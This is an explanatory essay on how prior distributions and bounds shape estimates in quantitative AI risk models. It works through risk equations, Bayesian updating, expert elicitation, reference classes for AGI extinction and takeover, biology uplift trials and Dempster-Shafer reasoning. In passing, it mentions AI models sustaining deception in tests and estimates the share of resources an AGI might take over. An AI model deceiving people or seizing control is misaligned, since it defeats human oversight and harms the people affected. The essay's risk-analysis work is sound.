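# How bounds and prior distributions affect estimates in AI risk models

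## Priors, bounds and posteriors in an AI risk model

An AI risk model estimates how much harm AI systems could cause and how probable that harm is. It splits the path from a hazard to the harm into parts that can be estimated separately. Few of these parts have known values, so the modeller gives each one a probability distribution, which describes the possible values and how probable each one is. Many of these distributions have a bound, a lowest or highest value beyond which the probability is zero. The modeller chooses the distributions and bounds before running the model, and when data are scarce, these choices can affect the result as much as the evidence does.

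The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define those methods and that the field has not agreed on them.

### The risk equation

AI risk, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define it, combines the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the severity of their outcomes. For deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break this down into four factors:

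harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, 50 criminal groups each launch four attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million of harm a year.

AI can raise any of the four factors. It may enable less skilled attackers to take part, let each group attack more often, help attacks get past defences, or increase the damage. The increase due to AI access is called the uplift. If AI raised the number of attempts from four to six and the success rate from 5% to 8%, annual harm would rise from $20 million to $48 million, an uplift of $28 million.

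Nobody knows these inputs exactly, though. The original $20 million estimate falls to $8 million with 20 groups instead of 50, and rises to $80 million with 200. The success probability also combines several uncertain quantities, because an attacker typically has to get into a network, run malicious code there, gain administrator rights and copy the files, and can fail at each step. To represent this uncertainty, a modeller replaces each number with a distribution, which makes the result a distribution too.

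### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose that one step of the attack depends on getting past a filter that an evaluator can test. The filter's failure rate, p, is unknown.

The prior distribution, or prior, is the set of probabilities the modeller gives to the possible values of p before using the test results. A modeller with no view on the failure rate might use a uniform prior, which gives equal probability to equal stretches of the range from 0 to 100%. The uniform prior belongs to the Beta family, a flexible set of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 that modellers often use for unknown probabilities. Two numbers set the shape of a Beta distribution, and both are 1 for the uniform prior, which is written Beta(1,1).

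The evaluator now runs ten independent trials, and the filter fails in two. The likelihood is the probability of this outcome for each possible value of p, which is 45 × p² × (1 − p)⁸. That probability is about 30% if the true failure rate is 20%, about 4% if it is 50%, and almost zero if it is 80%.

The posterior distribution, or posterior, gives the probabilities of the different values of p after taking the data into account. It is calculated by multiplying the prior by the likelihood at every value of p and rescaling the results so that the probabilities add up to one. For a Beta prior, this only requires addition. Adding the two failures to the first number and the filter's eight successes to the second turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(3,9). The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the posterior mean is 3/12, or 25%.

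The filter failed in two of the ten trials, or 20%, but the estimate is 25% because the prior has the same effect as two extra trials with one failure. Ten trials also leave the estimate quite uncertain. The 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from about 6% to 52%.

A second modeller, who expects the filter to work well, might start from Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%. After the same ten trials, this modeller's posterior is Beta(3,17), with a mean of 15%, well below the first modeller's 25%. With enough data, the choice between these two priors hardly matters. If the evaluator runs 1,000 trials and sees 200 failures, the first modeller's estimate is 20.1% and the second's is 19.9%.

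### Inference and propagation

The filter example is a case of inference, in which data can correct a poor prior. Many AI risk models instead use their distributions for propagation, which carries the uncertainty of the inputs through to the output without a likelihood. They do this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one random value for each factor, multiplies the values and records the product. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded products form a distribution of results. SaferAI, the organisation behind the method of Murray and colleagues, runs its models this way on distributions that it fits to experts' estimates.

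A simulation of this kind does not correct its inputs. If the success probability is given a Beta(3,9) distribution, the result is the same whether that distribution is based on ten trials or on one expert's hunch. Running ten million draws instead of ten thousand reduces the simulation's random noise but not any error in the input. Evidence still reaches such a model through the experts. Murray and colleagues, for instance, ask them what an attacker's success rate would be with an AI system that can solve test tasks up to a given difficulty, and the answers go into the calculation, including any errors.

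An experiment in the same paper illustrates how uncertain the inputs can be. For a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm, the team estimated a 50% chance that the attackers would get their code to run, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak. They then raised the figure to 85% and showed the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, telling him only that some values might be false. He found it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, with a range from 40% to 80%. The team counts this as a success for its review process because 60% is closer to the original than to the false figure. That is a reasonable reading, but his estimate was also above the original, as one would expect if the false figure had pulled it upwards. One reviewer's answer isn't enough to establish whether it did. In the risk equation, raising the probability of this one step from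 50% to 60% increases the estimated harm by a fifth, and a simulation would carry the full increase into its results.

The two uses work well together when some data exist. A modeller can infer the filter's failure rate from trials and use the posterior in the simulation, alongside factors based only on expert judgment. Jackson and colleagues describe this kind of updating, with new data from benchmarks, incidents and exercises in which testers attack a system, as one of the main attractions of Bayesian models.

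### Three kinds of limit

A natural bound follows from the definition of a quantity. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a number of attackers cannot be negative. These bounds are safe because they never exclude the true value, but they often do little to narrow the estimate. For example, the world's population is a natural upper bound on the number of attackers, but it is too high to be useful.

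An assumed bound is a limit that an expert or modeller chose and that the true value could exceed, such as "no more than 200 groups will try this". In propagation, the simulation never draws a value above 200. In inference, the effect is harder to notice. A prior that gives zero probability to every value above 200 leads to a posterior that does the same, whatever the data, because zero times any likelihood is zero. So the conclusion from the filter example, that enough data bring different priors together, holds only for values that the prior allows.

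The end of a measuring range differs from both of these because it reflects a lack of data. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to test AI systems, have a hardest task and a maximum score. Murray and colleagues describe a benchmark as saturated when systems achieve near-perfect scores on it, so that it no longer separates one system from another. If two systems both solve all 40 tasks of a test, their scores are identical, even if one is only just good enough for the hardest task and the other is far beyond it. In the terms of the filter example, the likelihood is almost flat above the top of the test because a perfect score is about equally probable for every capability in that region. The posterior there therefore keeps the shape of the prior. The top of the test becomes an assumed bound only if somebody enters it as the highest capability a system could have, which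 is easy to do without noticing.

Murray and colleagues guard against saturation by choosing benchmarks on which the best current systems score well below the maximum, but this works only until newer systems score close to it.

### Few incidents, rare events, fast change

In many fields the distinctions between priors, bounds and posteriors would matter little in practice, because data would soon outweigh the prior. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records. AI risk modellers have no such check, Jackson and colleagues write, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, contrasts cyber intrusions, which are common enough to yield statistics, with existential risks from AI, which have no history of repeated events. Even the records of cyberattacks lack the information AI risk modellers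 need most. According to Jackson and colleagues, public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and as attackers come to use AI routinely, it becomes harder to find attacks without it for comparison.

Rare events are also hard to estimate because their probabilities are close to the natural bound at zero, where a small absolute error is a large relative one. Estimating 1% instead of 0.1% is an error of less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the expected harm by ten. A record without any events still provides some information. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how frequent they can be. But how much a modeller can conclude from such a record again depends on the prior.

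Studies that measure how much an AI system helps people with a task are expensive, apply to one system and go out of date quickly. As AI improves, an assumed bound that looked generous when an expert set it may be too low a year later, and a test that separated the best systems may no longer do so. Waiting for real-world attack statistics does not solve this, because AI capabilities change at the same time as the statistics, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of capability. Jackson and colleagues warn that with so little data, small changes in the assumptions can produce large differences in the outcome.

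### What experts are asked

Where data are missing, modellers turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates and their uncertainty from experts. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, then answer again in private without having to agree. For each quantity they give four numbers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that asking for the extremes first makes experts consider how the value could turn out very low or very high, and keeps them from sticking too closely to their best guess. Asking for "plausible"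 values discourages useless answers, such as bounds of 0 and 1 for a probability. Confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the true value probably lies outside the range they just gave, which few experts mean.

The question about confidence is included because experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-question format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* and found that ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. The ranges were still too narrow, but this was a clear improvement on earlier studies.

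Experts choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess for a success rate is 30%, and the expert is 50% confident that the rate lies between 10% and 60%. To get a 90% range, Hemming and colleagues multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/50, which gives −6% and 84%. A success rate can't be negative, so they cut the range off at 0.

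The expert gave even odds that the truth lay outside the range, so the highest value, 60%, was not a bound. It becomes one only if the modeller chooses a distribution that stops there, and the expert's four numbers do not determine that choice. Hemming and colleagues state that the basic protocol was not designed to elicit a probability distribution, and that it leaves open whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a mode.

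### Four positions

Some modellers, including SaferAI, fit bounded distributions to experts' answers. SaferAI uses a Beta distribution for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a Beta distribution rescaled to a chosen minimum and maximum, with its shape set by those bounds and a most likely value. Advocates of uniform priors spread the probability evenly over the allowed range to avoid favouring any value before the data arrive. Others build the prior from past cases, but the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that the cases proposed for human extinction through AI, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Lohn argues against reducing the uncertainty to a single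 probability and would have experts state separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome.

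## Uniform priors, and priors built from past cases

Fitting a PERT distribution requires a most likely value, but often nobody has good grounds for choosing one. The traditional solution is the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possibility when there is no reason to think one more probable than another. For a quantity that can lie anywhere in a range, this leads to a uniform prior.

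### The case for a uniform prior

A uniform prior is easy to inspect. A reader who sees "uniform from 0 to 1" knows the whole assumption and can object to it, which is harder with a curve fitted to an expert's answers. A uniform prior also takes no skill to set up, and data soon outweigh it because, as in the filter example, it has the weight of only two extra trials.

It also gives an answer when the event of interest has never happened. Suppose attackers have tried a method n times without success, and p is the unknown chance that an attempt works. The likelihood of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The first number of the Beta distribution now counts successes and the second counts failures, so n failures turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(1, n + 1), which has a mean of 1/(n + 2). Integration leads to the same result. The estimate is the average of p over the range from 0 to 1, with each value weighted by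 its likelihood:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession for an unbroken run of failures. After eight failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/10, and after 98 it is 1/100.

After n failures, the chance that the next m attempts also all fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After eight failures, for example, there is an even chance that at least one of the next nine attempts succeeds. So the rule gives an event that has not happened yet roughly a 50% chance of happening in a further period as long as the one already observed.

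### Flat on one scale, uneven on another

A prior that is uniform on one scale can be far from uniform on another. Suppose two modellers, neither of whom has looked at any data, believe that a certain kind of attack succeeds between one and ten times a year. One puts a uniform prior on this rate, which gives a mean of 5.5 and a 56% chance of more than five successful attacks a year. The other puts a uniform prior on the average time between successful attacks, which is one divided by the rate and so lies between a tenth of a year and a full year. This range covers the same possibilities, but the expected rate is now only 2.6 a year, and the chance of more than five falls to 11%.

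The difference arises because rates from five to ten cover more than half of the rate scale, while the corresponding waiting times, from 0.1 to 0.2 years, cover only a ninth of the time scale. A prior that is flat in the rate has a density proportional to 1/t² in the waiting time t, so it gives much more weight to short waits.

Probabilities have the same problem. Many statistical models convert a probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because effects can be added on that scale without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. A uniform prior on p becomes a hump on the log-odds scale, centered on 0 (a probability of 50%), with half of its probability between −1.1 and 1.1.

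A modeller who wants a flat prior on the log-odds has to choose two endpoints, since no probability distribution can be flat over an infinite range. If the endpoints correspond to probabilities of 0.1% and 99.9%, this prior gives a 17% chance that p is below 1%, which is the region that matters for rare events. A prior that is flat in p over the same range gives that region a chance of about 1%.

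A thought experiment from an online essay shows how much the choice of bounds can affect an estimate. A cosmologist has no idea how probable some catastrophe is, so he spreads his belief evenly over orders of magnitude. He assigns a 1% chance that the probability lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to the next range up, and so on up to the range from 10% to 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his mean is about 1 in 230, and 90% of that comes from the top range. If he had started at 10⁻¹⁰ instead, each range would have held 10% of his belief and the mean would have been about 1 in 23. Raising the lower bound increases the estimate tenfold, even though values near that bound add almost nothing to the mean.

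The Jeffreys prior is statisticians' standard fix for the dependence on scale. Its formula gives matching results on every scale, so a modeller who works in log-odds and one who works in probabilities reach the same posterior. For a simple probability it is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has the weight of one trial instead of the uniform prior's two and puts more belief near 0 and 1. Its mean is still 50%, so it would also give the cosmologist a chance of catastrophe that he would surely reject.

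The result of a uniform prior also depends on how the possible outcomes are defined. In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant thought long-term prediction in such a young field was hopeless and defended a 50% prior on human survival. A critic replied that a uniform prior could produce almost any answer. One could treat the number of people alive after the arrival of transformative AI as uniform between zero and the population of an intergalactic civilisation, which makes extinction almost impossible. Or one could give each person a separate 50% chance of survival, so that about half of humanity survives and the chance that everyone dies is practically zero. The critic did not think these arguments were good, but said they had the same structure as the original one. The first participant conceded that the choice of distribution matters and suggested that the uncertainty might be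 of a kind that no probability captures. The critic preferred ordinary reasoning with very wide intervals.

I think the critic's point is hard to answer for questions like this. Assigning equal probabilities works well when the problem itself defines the possibilities, as with the six faces of a die.

### A first guess from comparable projects

Laplace's rule starts from a chance of 1/2 on the first trial, which is odd for an ambitious technology. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calculated the effect of replacing that chance with a figure taken from comparable projects. He wanted to estimate when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded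 the field, and treated each year without AGI as a failed trial.

Under Laplace's rule, an observer in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. Counting months instead of years as trials would have raised that chance to 12/13, or 92%.

Davidson called his alternative a semi-informative prior. It replaces the 1/2 with a first-trial probability, f. In its simplest form the prior is Beta(1, 1/f − 1), which has a mean of f. After n failures it becomes Beta(1, 1/f − 1 + n), and the chance of success on the next trial is

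1/(1/f + n)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. After 64 failures, roughly the record from 1956 to the end of 2020, the estimated probability is 1/(2 + 64) = 1/66, or about 1.5% a year. With f = 1/300, it is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364, or about 0.27% a year.

The same 64 years of failure cut Laplace's estimate from 1/2 to 1/66 but lower the 1/300 estimate by less than a fifth. The two estimates differed by a factor of 150 at the start and still differ by a factor of 5.5 after 64 years. They would come within 10% of each other only after nearly 3,000 years of failure. So whether data soon outweigh the prior depends on how the number of trials compares with 1/f, and 64 trials are few for a technology that might take centuries.

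To choose f, Davidson looked at groups of comparable developments, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and thought that anything below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means about an even chance of success within the first 300 years.

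He also varied the definition of a trial. Instead of a calendar year, it could be a fixed percentage increase in the total research effort or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He used percentages because nobody knew even the order of magnitude of the effort required. Counting absolute amounts would have concentrated nearly all the probability in one or two orders of magnitude. This is the choice of scale again, and it mattered, because effort and computing power were growing fast and the years to 2036 would therefore contain many trials. His estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 were:

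| Definition of a trial | Low f | Central f | High f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For comparison, Laplace's rule with calendar years gives 20%. Davidson combined several versions by weighting each one, then updated the weights on the 64 years without AGI. A version that had given that outcome a probability of 50% gained weight relative to one that had given it 25%. He also reserved 10% to 20% for the possibility that AGI could never be built. His central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He stressed that the weights came from intuition. He concluded that the absence of AGI so far was not strong evidence against it by 2036. An estimate below about 5% had to come mainly from a low first-trial probability.

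These figures are now of historical interest. By design, they exclude evidence about how close AI systems already were to AGI. Forecasts that use such evidence now give much earlier dates. Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

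### Reference classes for extinction and takeover

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff relied more heavily on past cases than Davidson, who used them to set one number in a formula. Freitas-Groff collected reference classes, sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might plausibly belong to, and used the frequency of catastrophe in each as a prior.

Freitas-Groff bases the argument for this on research on forecasting. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who wrote in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He adds that people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and that for these a record of similar cases at least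 suggests the right order of magnitude.

His classes for extinction and serious malfunction include these:

| Reference class | Quantity estimated | Lowest | Highest | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
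| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0 | 0.104% | 0.072% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | close to 0 | 58.5% | 2.29% |

Depending on how he combined the classes, the prior for human extinction through AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means between about 0.03% and 4%. He also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, using classes that included the share of land that humans use and the share of assets that governments and companies hold. These estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. On these priors, takeover is a much larger concern than extinction, and most of the classes do not support odds of extinction above one half.

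Past cases do not always replace an abstract prior, as the class of threatening inventions shows. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero and the estimate depends on what the modeller assumes beforehand. Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 0.61%, comes from applying the Jeffreys prior to 81 inventions without an extinction. A uniform prior would give about twice as much. He notes that these estimates depend heavily on the prior.

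The averaging method matters at least as much. His weighted arithmetic mean for the share of resources that a newly intelligent species takes over is 5.99%. The weighted geometric mean of the same cases, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is 0.0141%, about 425 times lower.

Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough exercise, and some of its summary figures can't be right. For example, the weighted mean for the share of the economy that AI might run is 30.5%, which is below the lowest value of 34.3%.

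A more basic objection is that somebody has to choose the classes. Someone who is worried about AI can point to the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, and someone who isn't can point to asteroids. The means for those two classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own, and the classes don't help settle the dispute. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people also use past cases to end a discussion, by dismissing any objection as the sort of intuition the method is meant to replace.

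Freitas-Groff accepts that every stage requires judgment, including choosing which cases belong to a class, measuring them and weighting each class. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of their frequencies gives some indication of which estimates are reasonable. The exercise also shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He answers Yudkowsky's complaint by saying that the classes should start a discussion and leave room for later adjustment.

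This reply seems right to me about revealing assumptions. If two people disagree because one thinks of mammoths and the other of asteroids, they can at least argue about which comparison is better. The spread of frequencies is weaker evidence because it depends on which classes Freitas-Groff happened to collect. It also does not answer the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the cases bears on whether people will lose control of AI. But using a uniform prior also requires judgment, because the modeller still has to choose a scale and a list of outcomes.

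### Uplift from a randomised trial

For some quantities in a risk model, a modeller can build a prior from experiments that measure something close to the real case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much language models help beginners in a biology laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

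The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with access greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. With a uniform prior for each group, the posterior means are 6.3% with language models and 7.7% without, a ratio of 0.82. If a modeller instead centres the priors on the forecasts and gives each the weight of 20 participants, the posterior means are 9.7% and 7.7%, a ratio of 1.26. The whole trial had only nine successes, so a prior of modest weight is enough to change whether language models appear to lower or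 raise the success rate.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the five tasks as related and pulls the estimated effect for each one towards their average. The results for the other tasks act somewhat like a prior for any single task. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. In the model, the ratio for the core sequence rose from 0.79 to 1.32. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimated uplift was 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

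Hong and colleagues describe their model's prior distributions only as "weakly informative" and say that these priors softly constrained the parameters to a reasonable range. The paper does not give the distributions, though they have published the code. The omission matters because the model works in log-odds, where a prior that looks vague may heavily favor some success rates over others. For instance, a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 puts about 65% of its probability on success rates below 1% or above 99%. Nothing suggests that the team used such a prior.

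The team compared four versions of the model, which differed in whether they pooled across tasks and whether they allowed for differences in participants' skill. The pooled estimates were broadly similar, while those for individual tasks differed. In a test of how well each version predicted data left out of the fit, the chosen model scored −309.0 and the same model without pooling across tasks scored −310.8, a small difference. These comparisons test the model's structure, but they do not show how far the result would move under other prior distributions.

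A risk modeller could use the estimate of 1.42 and its interval as a prior for uplift in a similar task. Entering 2.62 as a maximum would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues call it a "credible upper bound", but in their model 2.5% of the probability lies above it. It also applies to novices using mid-2025 AI models, and the team warns against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

Even with trial results, the modeller has to decide which cases are relevant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers biology tasks that people do at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy on these tasks from about 5% to over 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The groups with and without access did about equally well on one set of long virology questions. The computer tasks are probably a better guide to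 the planning stage of an attack, and the physical trial a better guide to the laboratory stage. A prior that applied either result to the whole attack would be wrong for part of it.

### Priors from language models and component ratings

Experts are expensive to consult, so some statisticians have tried asking language models for priors. In a 2024 workshop paper, *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues told models such as GPT-4 to answer as an expert and return a distribution in a fixed format. They compared some of the answers with priors that six psychology researchers had given in an earlier study. For correlations, the models' Beta distributions had little in common with the researchers'.

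In a second test, on December weather in 25 cities, Selby and colleagues counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict the weather better than the language model's prior did. In many cases it needed none, because the prior was confident and wrong. The language models did better for some of the larger cities, perhaps because their training data contained more about those cities.

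Those systems are old, but overconfidence persists in newer models. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression analysis* evaluates several, including Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on data about heart disease and the strength of concrete. The models correctly suggested whether each factor raised or lowered the outcome, but their moderately informative priors were often too narrow to agree well with the data.

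One remedy is to correct the AI system's output before it enters the prior. Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, consider priors built from data that an AI system has generated or labelled. Suppose human reviewers would judge 20% of a system's answers harmful, but an AI grader marks 30% of them. If the AI labels carry γ times the weight of the human ones, the estimate settles at

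(20% + γ × 30%)/(1 + γ)

With equal weights, γ is 1 and the estimate is 25%. Adding human labels does not remove this error if the modeller increases the weight of the prior in proportion. Choi and O'Hagan therefore use a sample with human labels to adjust the AI-generated data first. For a simple average, it is enough to make the average of the AI values match the average of the human values on that sample. For other numerical outcomes, they suggest replacing each AI value with the human value of the same rank. They report that the correction reduces bias and improves coverage, which is how often the credible intervals contain the true value. The correction requires real labels, which a modeller can get for a filter or a grader but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

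*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) uses priors to monitor an AI system after its release. The method divides the system's risk into parts from its data, hardware and models, and sets the prior for each part from initial ratings of these components. When the system behaves unexpectedly, the method revises the three estimates and can restrict use of the component that appears responsible.

Banerjee and Raju prove that the ratings become accurate under certain assumptions, but they also state that behaviour alone may not reveal how much each component contributes. In that case, the priors affect how much is attributed to each component. As a simplified example, suppose the three components have independent normal priors and the monitor learns only that their sum is ten points higher than expected. Bayes' rule then divides the ten points in proportion to their prior variances. If the variance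 is 8 for the hardware and 1 for each of the other two, the hardware estimate rises by eight points, even though no observation was specific to the hardware.

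## The case against using a single prior

With a uniform prior, the chance that an untested filter fails its first trial is 50%. If an evaluator then runs 200 trials and the filter fails exactly 100 of them, the chance that it fails the next trial is still 50%, even though the evaluator now knows far more about the filter. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, counts this among the difficulties of representing ignorance with one prior.

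*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives an engineering example in which any of three components could have caused a system to fail. An expert on component A puts the chance that A was the cause at 30% and knows nothing about B and C. The principle of indifference then gives B and C 35% each, which Sentz and Ferson consider a very precise statement for someone completely ignorant about both. The alternative is to assign the remaining 70% to "B or C" without dividing it. This is the central idea of Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, building on earlier work by Arthur Dempster.

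### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this theory to AI risk. He separates randomness from ignorance. The roll of a die is random, but a person who has not seen all the sides is also ignorant of what is on them. He argues that probability works well for randomness but much less well for ignorance, which dominates questions about AI catastrophe. For example, a test may show that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

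His main illustration is a six-sided die of which only three sides are visible. One of these has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll have three different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence for a star? | 1/6 | One side of the six certainly has a star |
| How probable is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
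| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two sides are certainly blank |

The Belief in a star answers the question about evidence. Plausibility is 1 minus the Belief that the outcome will not happen, here 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. A Belief of 1/6 in a star does not imply a Belief of 5/6 in a blank, because the three unknown sides count for neither. If somebody revealed those sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

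### Triplets of confidence

Lohn writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that it will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is the ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

To get a single probability from a triplet, Lohn divides C by C + N, which leaves out the ignorance. Very different triplets can therefore produce the same probability. In one study he uses, a group concerned about AI gave a 25% probability of human extinction through AI by 2100. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] fits that estimate and describes an expert who has no ignorance and is 75% certain that extinction will not happen, so the Plausibility of extinction is only 25%. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] also fits, since 0.001/0.004 is 25%, but it describes an expert who has almost no evidence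 either way, and the Plausibility of extinction is 99.7%. A policymaker who hears only "25%" cannot tell whether the expert has strong evidence or hardly any.

The study's sceptical group gave a probability of 0.1%, 250 times lower than the concerned group's 25%. Lohn points out that the two groups could still have had the same Belief in extinction. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against extinction and about how much they don't know. Lohn does not claim that the groups thought this. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction, because the concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

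Converting a triplet to a probability also requires a choice. If an analyst splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead of leaving it out, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 49.9%, and the chance of a star on the die rises from 33% to 42%. Triplets let an analyst postpone choosing a prior for the unknown part, but the analyst still has to choose one to get a single probability.

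An analyst may also doubt the expert. Lohn explains the adjustment with a courtroom witness who is 80% reliable and accuses the defendant. Her testimony supports an 80% Belief in guilt but no Belief in innocence, because if she is unreliable, the jury has learned nothing from her. Similarly, an analyst who considers an expert 30% reliable multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, so the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dividing C by C + N still gives a probability of 20%, but the discount lowers Belief from 20% to 6% and raises Plausibility from 20% to 76%.

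### Combining two experts

In his appendix, Lohn combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and are otherwise certain that it won't happen. After a discount to 30% reliability, expert A has the triplet [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and expert B has [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule multiplies each of A's three numbers by each of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.06) | B: no catastrophe (0.24) | B: ignorance (0.7) |
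|---|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.045)** | 0.0027, catastrophe | 0.0108, conflict | 0.0315, catastrophe |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.255)** | 0.0153, conflict | 0.0612, no catastrophe | 0.1785, no catastrophe |
| **A: ignorance (0.7)** | 0.0420, catastrophe | 0.1680, no catastrophe | 0.4900, ignorance |

Ignorance is compatible with either outcome, so a cell that combines one expert's ignorance with the other's certainty about an outcome counts toward that outcome. The three catastrophe cells add up to 0.0762 and the two conflict cells to 0.0261. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − 0.0261, which gives [0.078, 0.419, 0.503]. Ron Yager's alternative adds the conflict to the ignorance instead, which gives [0.076, 0.408, 0.516]. The results are similar here because there is little conflict.

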